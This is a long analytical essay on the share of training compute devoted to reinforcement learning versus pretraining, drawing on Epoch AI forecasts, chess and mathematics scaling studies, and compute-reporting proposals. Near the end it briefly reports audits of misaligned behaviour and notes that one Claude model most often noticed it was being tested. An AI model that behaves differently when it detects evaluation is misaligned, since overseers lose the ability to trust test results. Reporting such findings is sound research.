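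The chart shows even less about RL. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so OpenAI could multiply its RL compute by ten without changing the chart. Pachocki acknowledges this limitation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the OpenAI post lists advances outside pretraining among the things a limit on loss would miss. 机器之心 also reports calls for Google to publish its own loss curve. That would allow a closer comparison of the companies' base models, but outsiders would still need separate figures for RL.

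## What share of training compute goes to RL, and how fast has it grown?

Before reasoning models, RL accounted for a very small share of training compute. In a joint article, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers write that pretraining made up 90–99% of the total while the EU was drafting its AI Act. RL was only part of the remaining 1–10%, which covered all post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most models until September 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio was over 500 to 1, measured in GPU-hours.

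The first reasoning models raised the share only a little. One guess, in the joint article, is that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-4o, its probable base model. R1-Zero's RL took about 0.4% as many FLOP as V3's pretraining. In June 2025, Patel and AJ still described developers' spending on RL as generally small, especially compared with pretraining.

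Estimates of total training compute are too rough to find the RL share by subtracting a base model's compute from the reasoning model's total. In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 3.8 × 10²⁵, a figure it inferred from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models of known size, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error that would hide an RL stage of 10%. Epoch did not apply the method to o1 or o3, because reasoning models also score higher by using extra compute while answering.

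Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives total training compute for two reasoning models, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. The o1 total is explicitly a guess that assumes a small post-training stage, so it isn't evidence that the stage was small. The R1 total is consistent with two different splits between pretraining and RL. Estimating V3's pretraining with the 6ND rule and adding Epoch's original estimate for R1's RL gives 3.9 × 10²⁴, which rounds to 4 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's own per-token figure implies 3.7 × 10²⁴ for pretraining, and adding almost any small amount of RL to that also gives a total that rounds to 4 × 10²⁴.

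### The forecast that RL would catch up by 2026

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI asked how long RL could keep growing at the pace of OpenAI's jump from o1 to o3, which was tenfold in four months. The forecast rests on three assumptions:

- The largest RL runs were somewhere near R1's, which Epoch AI then put at 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
- RL compute would keep growing tenfold every three to five months.
- The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and this frontier was growing about fourfold a year.

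Growing tenfold every three to five months means growing 250-fold to 10,000-fold a year. At that rate, RL would soon need more compute than any developer was using to train a whole model. Josh You concluded that RL compute would probably reach the frontier of total training compute by 2026, then slow to that frontier's growth rate of fourfold a year.

The meeting date follows from the size of the gap and the difference between the two growth rates. If RL compute starts at R and the frontier at F, and RL grows tenfold every m months, the number of months until they meet is

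t = log₁₀(F/R) / (1/m − log₁₀(4)/12).

With the original figures and m = 4, the gap is a factor of 167, or 2.22 powers of ten. The gap shrinks by 0.20 powers of ten each month, so it closes in 11 months. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates and starting points, always with a frontier of 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2025.

| RL compute in May 2025 | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
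|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP (original estimate for R1) | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (recount for R1-Zero) | July 2026 | December 2026 | July 2027 |
| 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP (o3, if o1 matched the recount) | March 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |

With the corrected starting point, RL compute catches up with frontier training compute 6 to 11 months later. An error of about 45-fold causes such a short delay because the assumed growth is so fast. The last row may be the fairest, since OpenAI had already released o3 by May 2025, and its starting point removes more than half of the delay. The frontier figure is also uncertain. Epoch's list has Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and using that instead of 10²⁶ would add two to four months.

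The growth rate matters most, but it was estimated from a single pair of models. Josh You warned that growth might stall if developers ran short of suitable hard problems, or if training on mathematics and code did not carry over to less clear-cut work. By September 2025, Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than another year.

The forecast compares RL compute with the largest total training run anywhere, but RL can overtake pretraining within a single model long before it reaches that level. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a model trained with that much compute in total, RL would account for half at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than a third of the largest run in the forecast.

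### How large was the RL stage of GPT-5?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, partway through the forecast period. Epoch AI's best guess was that training it took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, including RL. That would make GPT-5 the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor.

How much less training compute GPT-5 used than GPT-4.5 depends on the estimate for GPT-4.5. The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also estimated from benchmark scores. The article on GPT-5 uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would buy 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation. With the lower figure, the difference between the two models is smaller than the typical error of estimates based on benchmark scores.

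Epoch AI had no direct evidence about GPT-5's RL, so it reasoned from what OpenAI could have done in the time available. Extra compute brought better returns in post-training than in pretraining, which gave OpenAI a reason to expand RL on a mid-sized model. But to match GPT-4.5's total training compute, OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more high-quality training tasks, and competition from Anthropic and others left little time for either. Epoch concluded that OpenAI scaled post-training on the smaller model as far as it could and then released the result. This argument limits how much compute RL could have used, because the total includes both pretraining and RL, but it doesn't give a figure for RL alone.

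The growth trend offers a rough check. GPT-5 came out four months after o3, and at tenfold every three to five months its RL would have been 6 to 22 times as large. The answer then depends on what o3 used:

- If o3's RL took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the original estimate for R1, GPT-5's would have taken between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁶. The low end is three-quarters of the estimated total for the whole model, and the high end is more than twice that total.
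- If o3's RL took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times the recount for R1-Zero, GPT-5's would have taken between 8 × 10²³ and 2.8 × 10²⁴, or 2–6% of the total.

The first calculation leaves little or no room for pretraining. If the total is about right, either o3's RL was smaller than estimated from the old R1 figure or growth had already slowed. The second calculation could easily be too low, because o1 may have used far more RL than R1. With a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, RL's share could be as low as a few percent or as high as half.

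The figures above cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's research compute budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Did RL catch up?

RL has caught up with pretraining in GPU time for at least some developers. xAI claimed rough parity between the two for Grok 4 in July 2025, and Cursor claimed in 2026 that additional training had overtaken its base models' pretraining. In a December 2026 online lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) said that RL now uses more compute than pretraining "on balance", and that much of RL's compute goes to generating rollouts. According to the lecture, large runs use more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks and about a million environments.

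Lambert gives the example of Beam, which Reflection pretrained on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for just under four weeks. Reflection then ran RL on about 10,500 of the same chips for four weeks, with more than 100 million rollouts. Pretraining therefore used at most 4.1 million GPU-hours and RL about 7.1 million, so RL took at least 63% of the two stages' GPU time.

RL may or may not have used more FLOP than pretraining. Pretraining used about 14% of the chips' capacity for useful arithmetic, but Reflection gives no utilisation figure for RL. RL would account for about 38% of the total FLOP at 5% utilisation and about 71% at 20%. The two stages would have used equal FLOP if RL utilisation averaged roughly 8%. Most published RL runs with enough detail to check have been below 8%, but Beam ran on newer hardware with software that kept the generators' batches full.

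Beam also lets us measure growth without relying on a closed developer's chart. R1-Zero's RL took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as its base model's pretraining. For Beam, the ratio was at least 171%, a 45-fold rise in under two years. A GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, so at 5–20% utilisation Beam's RL took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 250 to 1,000 times as many as R1-Zero's. Even the slowest growth in You's forecast would have given a 10,000-fold rise in 20 months. Reflection is not one of the biggest spenders, so RL compute in the largest closed runs may have grown faster than it did from R1-Zero to Beam.

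No public evidence supports the stricter form of the forecast, in which RL reaches the size of the largest total training runs. If those runs used 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2025 and grew fourfold a year, they would have reached about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2026. Beam's RL could not have reached 10²⁶ FLOP at 16-bit precision, even with every chip working at full speed. Radar Digital reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total. RL seems to have caught up with pretraining partly because leading models did not need the enormous pretraining runs that the forecast used as its benchmark.

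Estimates of the trend for closed models are still guesswork. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) described the data on RL scaling as thin, and closed developers have not disclosed enough since then to change that.

### What share would be best?

A developer might give RL half of its training compute because that split produces the best model, or because it has spare chips and a base model that is expensive to replace. Finding the best split requires training many models with different amounts of pretraining and RL, which would be far too expensive at full scale. Shen and colleagues trained such a set of models on chess.

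In one chess study, researchers pretrained models on human games from the website Lichess, writing each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of only 81. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning traces that listed several ways the game might continue before choosing a move. During RL, the models solved chess puzzles and earned a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, for models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. Starting RL from an earlier pretraining checkpoint left more of the compute budget for RL, but the starting model was weaker.

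Two regularities emerged. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after a given amount of RL, and the more RL they had received, the more closely the scores followed the loss. Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combined these in one equation:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

Here R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt, L is its pretraining loss, N is its number of parameters, T is its number of pretraining tokens, and C is the FLOP used for RL. The first term is the predicted score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The function g is the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL compute, and it depends about twice as strongly on the amount of data as on model size.

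They also had an equation for the pretraining loss, so they could score training plans without running them. They considered 13 model sizes and 260 compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, and tried about 400 ways of dividing each budget between pretraining and RL. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did. At small budgets, extra pretraining helps more than extra RL because the pretrained model is still too weak for RL to improve it much. As the budget grows, further pretraining brings smaller gains, so the best share for RL rises.

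The upward trend in the best RL share is better established than the exact percentages. A range of shares gives almost the same predicted score as the best one. Shen and colleagues show the range that comes within 0.001 or 0.005 of the best score, and the whole range moves up as the compute budget grows. But when they predicted the results of the 680-million-parameter runs from the smaller models alone, the typical error was 0.048, almost ten times the wider tolerance. Some of that error would affect the scores for every share equally and would not change which share is best, but the rest could.

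The best share also depends on which measure of performance the developer wants to improve. RL improved the models' first attempts at every size. For the larger models, it did little to raise the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that chance more. Based on the same experiments, a developer that cared mainly about success within 16 attempts would choose a lower RL share.

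### Why the chess result doesn't give a figure for large models

The two shares are not a sound basis for estimating the share for a much larger model. A straight line through them, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches about 43% at 100 billion parameters, but the largest budget in the calculation was 10²¹ FLOP, 100,000 times smaller than a run of 10²⁶. The equation also describes only the middle part of an RL run, where each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the score. Real improvement levels off, while the equation eventually predicts that the model will solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Only the runs with 20-million-parameter models went on long enough to show a ceiling, which ranged from 12% to 47% depending on how well Shen and colleagues had pretrained the models.

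Pretraining data also reduces loss at a different rate in chess than in ordinary language. In the fitted equation for pretraining loss, the part that more data can remove is inversely proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.68, compared with about 0.28 in the best-known study of ordinary language. The best point to switch to RL should therefore differ as well. A language model also needs pretraining for much more than one game, including knowledge that no puzzle would test.

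Shen and colleagues repeated part of the work with mathematics, using a 1-billion-parameter language model with 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion pretraining tokens. Both regularities held, which supports the form of the equation. They did not calculate a best RL share for mathematics, so the experiment does not show whether the optimum would again be near 20% or 28%.

Even within chess, the optimum applies to FLOP, not chip time. The researchers chose FLOP so that their software's efficiency would not affect the result. They mention that 2,000 RL steps with a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 H200-hours. Utilisation would have been only about 1%, not counting the prompts, even if every answer had reached the length limit.

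If RL needs three times as many GPU-hours per FLOP as pretraining, a developer with a fixed number of chips would want less RL than the FLOP optimum suggests. At the best split, the ratio of compute between the two stages equals the ratio of the benefits from increasing each by 1%. With a fixed number of chips, this rule applies to GPU-hours rather than FLOP, so roughly 28% of the hours should go to RL, which is only about 11% of the FLOP. A developer that took the published 28% as a share of FLOP would be giving RL 54% of its chip time.

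### One run with several RL shares

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In RL, the model generates 100 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or 1 trillion tokens in total, and the trainer uses each rollout once. A judge model with 100 billion active parameters processes every rollout and generates 1,000 tokens about it.

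All the work runs on H100s. Pretraining, gradient updates and the judge's input processing reach 30% utilisation, while token generation reaches 3% for both the policy and the judge. Pretraining then takes 2.53 million GPU-hours. Each share in the table is the compute that row counts as RL, divided by the sum of that compute and pretraining compute.

| What counts as RL | RL FLOP | RL share of FLOP | RL GPU-hours | RL share of GPU-hours |
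|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates | 1.8 × 10²³ | 6.3% | 169,000 | 6.3% |
| Updates and generation | 2.4 × 10²³ | 8.2% | 730,000 | 22% |
| Updates, generation and the judge | 4.6 × 10²³ | 14.6% | 1.10 million | 30% |
| Same, with the trainer's chips waiting 75% of the time | 4.6 × 10²³ | 14.6% | 1.61 million | 39% |

The highest share is six times the lowest, although the model and rollouts are the same in each case. Counting generation raises the FLOP share by two percentage points but more than triples the share of GPU-hours, because decoding is slow. The judge adds more FLOP than generation does, because it has more than three times as many active parameters as the policy.

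The choice of unit also changes when this developer could say that RL had overtaken pretraining. If it counted GPU-hours, including the judge's but not waiting time, RL would overtake pretraining at about 2.3 trillion generated tokens. If it counted FLOP without the judge, the threshold would be about 11 trillion. With pretraining held fixed, the two dates would be less than three months apart if RL grew tenfold every four months, and about 14 months apart if it grew fourfold a year.

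## Does a unit of RL compute mean the same as a unit of pretraining compute?

Every RL share divides one count of operations by another, so it treats a FLOP of RL as equivalent to a FLOP of pretraining. The two are the same amount of arithmetic, but most people who ask for a compute total want to learn about the resulting model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives two reasons why pretraining compute was useful to regulators: scaling takes large amounts of scarce hardware and energy, which governments can track, and scaling laws roughly predict what a run of a given size will achieve. Governments can still track hardware and energy when RL is added to the total, but the total is as useful for predicting results only if RL compute improves models about as predictably as pretraining compute does, and at a similar rate.

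### How performance grows with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to find out how RL results depend on compute. Most of their experiments trained a conventional model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 of about 53,000 problems. Every 100 steps the policy attempted each of these 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on a graph. They then fitted this curve to the points:

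R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start of the curve, and R_C is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a policy starts at a pass rate of 25% and has a ceiling of 61%, with C_mid at 5,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. Its pass rate reaches 43% after 5,000 hours, 58% after 50,000 and 60.6% after 500,000. The last tenfold increase in compute adds less than three percentage points. In general, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times for B = 1 and 9 times for B = 2.

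Pretraining loss instead follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about the same percentage. With an exponent of 0.05, the reduction is 11%. Some of the contrast arises because RL performance is measured here by pass rate, which can't go above 100% and so has to level off. But Khatri and colleagues' best recipe levelled off at 61%, far below that limit. They also tried power laws for RL and found that the S-shaped curve gave much more stable fits.

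They tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the rest. When they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the measured pass rates stayed close to the prediction. For a larger mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. This is useful but more modest than what pretraining laws offer, which let a developer train small models and predict how a much larger one will perform. The equation here applies to one model and one dataset, and the test extended each run by a factor of two or three.

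More compute in this study also meant more passes over the same problems. At the usual 48 problems per step, 7,400 steps come to about seven passes. A developer that kept adding new problems might find a higher ceiling. Pretraining runs normally get more data as they get more compute.

For a compute total, the most important finding is that recipes differ in their ceilings, meaning the best performance they can reach with any amount of compute, as well as in their speed. Khatri and colleagues compared their own recipe, ScaleRL, with versions of those used for DeepSeek's, Qwen's, Mistral's and MiniMax's models, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. Some methods that looked better at small budgets did worse at large ones. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they varied group size. In one of the ScaleRL experiments, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit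 format raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

Other choices, such as how the trainer normalises advantages or orders the problems, mainly changed how fast the policy approached its ceiling. The asynchronous PipelineRL design also mainly affected speed, because its chips spent less time idle. That gain would disappear if C were measured in FLOP, so B and C_mid depend on how efficiently the software uses the chips as well as on how the policy learns.

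### How much information RL provides

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued, in an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that RL gives a model far less information to learn from than pretraining does for the same compute. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most text is partly predictable, so Ord estimates that for most of pretraining the next token gives the model only about 3 bits of information it could not have predicted.

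A pass-or-fail RL task provides at most 1 bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. It provides the full bit only when the policy succeeds half the time. The result is more predictable at higher success rates, so it provides only 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%.

By the usual FLOP rules, pretraining provides 3 bits for every 6N FLOP, and a rollout of T tokens provides 1 bit for every 8NT. Pretraining therefore provides 4T times as much information per FLOP. This ratio is 40,000 for rollouts of 10,000 tokens and 4 million for rollouts of a million tokens. Ord considers a million tokens a reasonable guess for agent tasks at the limit of o3's ability. His own rounded range for the ratio is 1,000 to 1,000,000.

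R1-Zero shows that the information gap between RL and pretraining is large, but is a poor guide to how much each improves a model. Its 5.3 million rollouts provided at most about 5.3 million bits on whether the answers were right, or less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining provided about 5.5 terabytes, over 8 million times as much, using roughly 250 times the FLOP. Yet the RL feedback multiplied the model's AIME accuracy by five. A few million bits about which reasoning works evidently helped more with competition mathematics than terabytes of further text would have.

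Ord anticipates much of this objection. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Some of the information in pretraining text is close to worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while information about success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Rewards for partial success can also carry more than 1 bit, though Ord doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits. The limit doesn't apply to distillation from specialist teachers, where the student gets feedback on every token.

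Ord argues that RL succeeds despite its low information rate because it teaches narrow skills deeply. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at the games they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targeted. If Ord is right, the two kinds of compute improve models in different ways, and an index based mostly on mathematics, science and coding will make RL look better than a broader test would.

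RL's low information yield also doesn't imply that its returns diminish faster. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for every gain, a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right without becoming flatter. A reader made this point in reply to Ord and suggested that growing answer length could flatten the curve. If answers get longer in proportion to the number of steps, as R1-Zero's roughly did, total tokens grow with the square of the number of steps. Using 100 times as much compute then allows only 10 times as many steps.

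### Gains that come from longer answers

Ord made a second argument later the same month, based on OpenAI's charts of o1's AIME accuracy against RL compute and against thinking time. The compute axes have no numbers, but by Ord's reading each covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in thinking time. The later chart for o3 fits this estimate, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

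Ord also found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from much longer answers, about 30 times longer in one example. RL also improved answers of a fixed length, but by less. A training total includes the one-time compute for RL but leaves out the extra compute that longer answers take every time someone uses the model. Suppose RL takes 10²⁴ FLOP and triples the length of a model's answers. If the model has 100 billion active parameters and served 1 trillion tokens a month before RL, it now serves 3 trillion, which takes another 4 × 10²³ FLOP a month. In under three months, the extra serving uses more compute than the RL run did.

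The main reply is that longer reasoning can be a product of RL. A base model told to write 30 times as much would mostly waste the extra tokens. One reader asked whether anyone thought xAI could match Grok 4 by giving its pretrained version 100 times as long to think. Ord agrees that models need RL to use long chains of thought productively, so the dispute is mostly about whether to attribute the gain to RL compute or inference compute. The result requires both, so any division of the credit is partly arbitrary.

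Ord's extrapolation is much easier to challenge. It combines the o1 charts with earlier estimates that increasing training compute 100-fold is worth about as much as increasing inference 1,000-fold. Since RL seemed to need twice as many powers of ten as inference, a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. This figure is very sensitive to its inputs. If RL needed only 1.5 times as many powers of ten as inference, the increase would be about 32,000-fold. One reply guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many powers of ten as pretraining, which would make it 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The slope also comes from one benchmark and one company's early recipes, and the ScaleRL experiments show that a better recipe can change both the slope and the performance ceiling.

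The wider conclusion, that AI no longer had a way to turn training compute into intelligence, assumed that pretraining had stalled. That was a fair description of OpenAI at the time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with the exception of GPT-4.5. Cotra and Denain found that the loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining is still improving. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

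### What the first RL compute bought

RL was extremely productive at first, whatever its returns at larger scales. At that stage, o1's RL probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Kaplan compared the two models' pretraining losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

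| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5, with a much larger pretraining run, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL.

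Epoch AI's compute estimates allow a rough comparison of gains per FLOP. If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, o1's RL took at most 3.8 × 10²⁴ and added at least 4 points per 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4.5 took between 2.6 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP more than GPT-4o, so its extra pretraining added between 0.14 and 0.4 points per 10²⁴ FLOP. By this calculation, a FLOP of early RL added at least ten times as many points as a FLOP of additional pretraining. The calculation is partly circular, because Epoch AI inferred the total for GPT-4o, and the lower total for GPT-4.5, from benchmark scores.

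The returns also fell quickly. If o1's RL took R FLOP and o3's took 10R, as OpenAI's chart suggests, then the first R added 15.5 points and the next 9R added 6.5. The average return per FLOP was therefore about 21 times lower in the second stage, whatever the value of R.

In all of these comparisons, the gain attributed to RL includes the effect of longer answers. GPT-4o answers directly, and the published scores don't show how o1 would have done with GPT-4o's token budget. Other things besides RL can also change between two models with the same loss. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than 3.5 Sonnet, and both came before Anthropic's first reasoning model, 3.7 Sonnet, so better fine-tuning data or other post-training may explain some of the gains in the table.

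The loss figures have weaknesses too. OpenAI measured them on its own code and, according to Mowshowitz, admits the sample is small. Two base models could predict that code equally well but differ on other text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons with its older models, though probably not the one between GPT-4o and o1.

A point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of ability either, because the statistical model behind the index determines the spacing, much as it does for IQ. A gap of 15.5 points may therefore represent more ability at one level than at another. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A set of online notes titled *Epoch AI* reports that few of them overlap with the public data, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The two versions still agree closely on o1,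 which Epoch AI puts at 142.7. For o3, Epoch AI gives 147.1, a little below Anthropic's 149.

Trends over time support a large effect from RL, but they don't isolate it. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Something other than RL may therefore have contributed, although the date is only an estimate.

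nostalgebraist (2024) makes a more detailed version of the argument, company by company, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of LessWrong comments begun that year. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggests that both accelerations came from large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later. But Anthropic's pretraining was also improving. Its loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, which could account for some of the faster progress.

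### Alternatives to a single total

The sum of pretraining and RL compute still measures the resources a developer used, but it is a poor guide to capability once RL is more than a small part of the total. Two models could each take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one with 1% of it in RL and the other with 50%, and the evidence above doesn't suggest they would be equally capable. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP has the same limitation as a guide to capability.

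One response is to weight RL compute by its effect, so that a FLOP of RL counts as however many FLOP of pretraining would have produced the same gain. But the weight isn't constant. Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in RL compute has the same effect as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which implies that each tenfold increase in RL matches a 2.15-fold increase in pretraining. The table applies this to a model whose pretraining took P FLOP.

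| RL compute rises from | Additional RL | Equivalent additional pretraining | Weight per FLOP of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01P to 0.1P | 0.09P | 1.15P | 13 |
| 0.1P to P | 0.9P | 1.15P | 1.3 |
| P to 10P | 9P | 1.15P | 0.13 |

Even under Ord's pessimistic rule, a FLOP of RL is initially worth 13 times as much as a FLOP of pretraining. It becomes worth less than a pretraining FLOP only when RL compute is about as large as pretraining compute, which is roughly where several developers are now. A different conversion would change the weights, but they would still fall by a factor of ten from each row to the next as long as every tenfold increase in RL compute brought the same gain.

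The weight would also depend on the recipe, the benchmark and the base model. Shen and colleagues' chess models, for instance, learned faster from RL when they had seen more pretraining data. Anyone setting an official weight would have to revise it whenever methods improved. Even the link between pretraining loss and capability is inconsistent. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss falling faster without a proportional acceleration in the capability index.

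Reporting capability directly avoids having to convert between RL and pretraining compute. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, along with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan favors the index partly because developers would have less incentive to game it. A developer under a limit on loss could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the learning rate at the end of pretraining, because customers never see the base model. To lower a finished model's score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

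Scores have their own problems as a replacement for compute. Unlike a compute budget, they exist only after training. Pachocki prefers loss partly because developers can measure it before RL begins. Scores also depend on how testers run the model. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A score also doesn't show what the model cost to train or how many other developers could afford to copy it.

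Publishing separate totals for pretraining and RL is the simplest alternative and probably the most useful. It needs no exchange rate, and readers who want a sum can add the figures. For the run in the previous section, the developer would report 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 2.4 × 10²³ for RL generation and updates, and 2.2 × 10²³ for the judge. If a better conversion appeared later, analysts could apply it to old models, which they couldn't do if the developer had published only the sum of 3.2 × 10²⁴.

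Separate totals would also help assess risk, which RL and pretraining compute may affect differently. Kaplan reports automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training in the same period. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan suggests that stronger base models learn the intended behaviour better, whereas heavy RL amplifies any mistake in the rewards. The evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested.

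The boundary between the two totals may become harder to draw. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier RL, and that they could move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Separate totals would therefore have to classify compute by the type of training rather than by the stage. A trillion tokens of text would count as pretraining at 6N FLOP each, even if the developer mixed them into its RL batches.
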